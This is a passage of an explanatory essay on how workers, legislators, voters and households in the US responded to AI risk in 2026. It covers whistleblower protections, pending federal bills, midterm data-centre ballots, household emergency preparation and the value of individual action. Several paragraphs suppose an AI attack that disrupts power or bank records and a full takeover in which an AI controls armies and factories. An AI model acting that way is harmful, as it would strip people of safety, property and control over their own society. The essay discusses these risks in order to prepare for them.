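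Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns, and outsiders have almost no way to check.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team may have only ordinary whistleblower law to rely on. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no law. But the bill was still pending in November, 18 months after Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it and despite his attempt to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower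 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Until it passes, employees would do well to ask a lawyer what protection they have before taking a concern outside the company.

There is some evidence that staff can influence their employers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, after massive pushback from employees. But he had given the group the same amount earlier in the year, and a donation is much easier to stop than a profitable training run. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that people who join a company to change it are far more likely to be changed by it.

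A single employee can also get politicians' attention. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats loudly demanding regulation that same week.

### Public officials

Members of Congress reacted to the Hugging Face attack within days, but none of the resulting bills has become law. A Senate bill on testing frontier models appeared on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down followed two days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By mid-September the House had one working week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios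 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again.

Legislators can take some actions without a new law. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies can decline, but from January Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. Hearings can start within weeks and give legislators evidence for a stronger bill, though they can't stop a dangerous model.

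Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass such a bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, but according to National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. Most bills need 60 Senate votes and Democrats have 56 seats, so the bill would need four Republican votes, as well as President Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the scale of the Republican defeat makes both more likely. An official who wants results sooner may do better at the state level, because Democrats won full control of six more states and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, suggest that states may move faster than Congress.

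### What organised voters achieved in 2026

The best evidence that ordinary people can win a vote on AI comes from local ballots about data centres. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided about 40 measures, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against data centres, estimates that the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but money didn't decide these votes.

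The votes may have done less to stop construction. The measures ranged from zoning rules to outright bans, and 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments. Those three totaled 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Analysts warn in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* that developers may also move to other states.

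State governments could have a larger effect. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data-centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned American expansion.

These campaigns were mostly not about AI takeover. In the Capital B story republished by Mother Jones, an organiser in Florida said the people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Fewer data centres might slow AI progress, but a company could satisfy these voters by building abroad, which would lower their bills without making its models safer.

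It is much less clear whether AI decided any seats in Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, consider its effect on the congressional results unclear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But in an October poll cited by Cato, less than 1% called them the most important issue, and Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of 11 issues. These results are compatible, because voters can consider an issue major and still think others matter more.

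Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favouring rapid AI adoption. This proves little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans were generally friendlier to data centres and had a terrible year, so the pattern may reflect party more than AI policy.

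Campaign spending is just as hard to interpret. Public First, a group partly funded by Anthropic that supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. NDTV Profit adds that blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, so Leading the Future could get what it wants with fewer allies in Congress.

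Organisers may gain more by making legislators fear voters than by replacing them. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective, quoted in a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear being at odds with voters more than they fear the industry's money. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he still publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

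Groups have to exist before a warning shot to make use of it. On September 16, eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. These organisations already had staff, members and contacts, while a group founded in response to the attack would probably still have been setting itself up.

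Even a well-organised response may take too long. The forum post describes a change of view, from trusting society to react over five to ten years to taking seriously a window of six months to two years. In that time, people might start building coalitions and debating laws but finish neither.

### Preparing a household

In a slow rivalry, a household mainly risks losing its income. One that spends $40,000 a year needs $20,000 in savings to get through six months without wages. It would need $1 million in shares that pay 4% a year to replace those wages permanently. Shares in companies that profit from AI would help, but most people can't buy enough to live on, so they would still depend on public payments and on courts that enforce their rights.

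Skills can lose their value while people are still learning them. By the same timing rule, a two-year course is worth what the skill would earn multiplied by the chance that employers will still pay a person for it. Work that requires physical presence or that the law reserves for people will probably last longer than work done entirely on a computer. Existing skills also need practice. Margaret Mitchell warned in CBS News that people lose skills when AI agents do the work for them. An accountant, for instance, could do one month's books by hand each year to stay able to spot an AI's mistakes.

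Stored supplies help if an AI, or the effort to remove one, cuts off power, payments or deliveries. A family without electricity needs much the same things whatever the cause, so official emergency advice is useful here even though it doesn't deal with rogue AI. The American government's Ready campaign recommends several days' food and a gallon of water per person per day, so a family of four needs 28 gallons (about 106 litres) for a week. The European Commission has urged households to be able to manage for at least 72 hours, and Sweden asks its residents to prepare for a week.

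Offline records are cheap and easy to neglect. A household could keep some cash, a battery radio, and paper copies of phone numbers, prescriptions and recent bank statements. If an attack corrupts a bank's records, a paper statement gives the customer some evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the bank will restore lost money. A week's supplies would not last through a shutdown of several months, like the one in the Washington exercise.

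None of this offers much protection in a complete takeover. Food might keep a family alive a little longer, but an AI that controlled the world's armies and factories could take the land they live on. Savings would be worthless if no one enforced property rights. Expensive preparations wouldn't help much either. Senator Jon Ossoff complained in his victory speech about technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of extinction. A bunker could help its owner avoid an engineered virus for some months, but the owner would still need a society to return to.

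### Whether individuals are powerless

Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robots' abilities, told CBS News that many people feel powerless over gradual disempowerment because resisting it would take an effort from all of society. One person can't stop it, but people who feel powerless often confuse whether they can protect themselves with whether they can help change the outcome for everyone.

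If 100,000 volunteers together raised the chance of a strong safety law by 10 percentage points, the average volunteer would raise it by one in a million. If the law would cut every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the average volunteer's work would lower their own risk by one in 100 million. Someone who cared only about their own safety would gain more from an ordinary precaution such as buying bottled water. Across 340 million Americans, though, the average volunteer's work would prevent an expected 3.4 deaths.

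Some household preparation also helps other people, since each family with a full cupboard makes an emergency shutdown slightly less costly for everyone.

The weak point in the volunteer example is the assumed 10 points, because nobody has measured how much a campaign, let alone a single letter to a legislator, reduces the risk of an AI takeover. The evidence on careers is no better. 80,000 Hours says a person's career is their top opportunity to make an impact and that the field urgently needs people in cybersecurity, policy and operations, but its advice on responding to the Hugging Face attack doesn't estimate how much difference one more person would make. A security engineer who could start next month has good reason to try anyway. For someone who would first need four years of training, the decision depends much more on how long they expect there will still be time to help.
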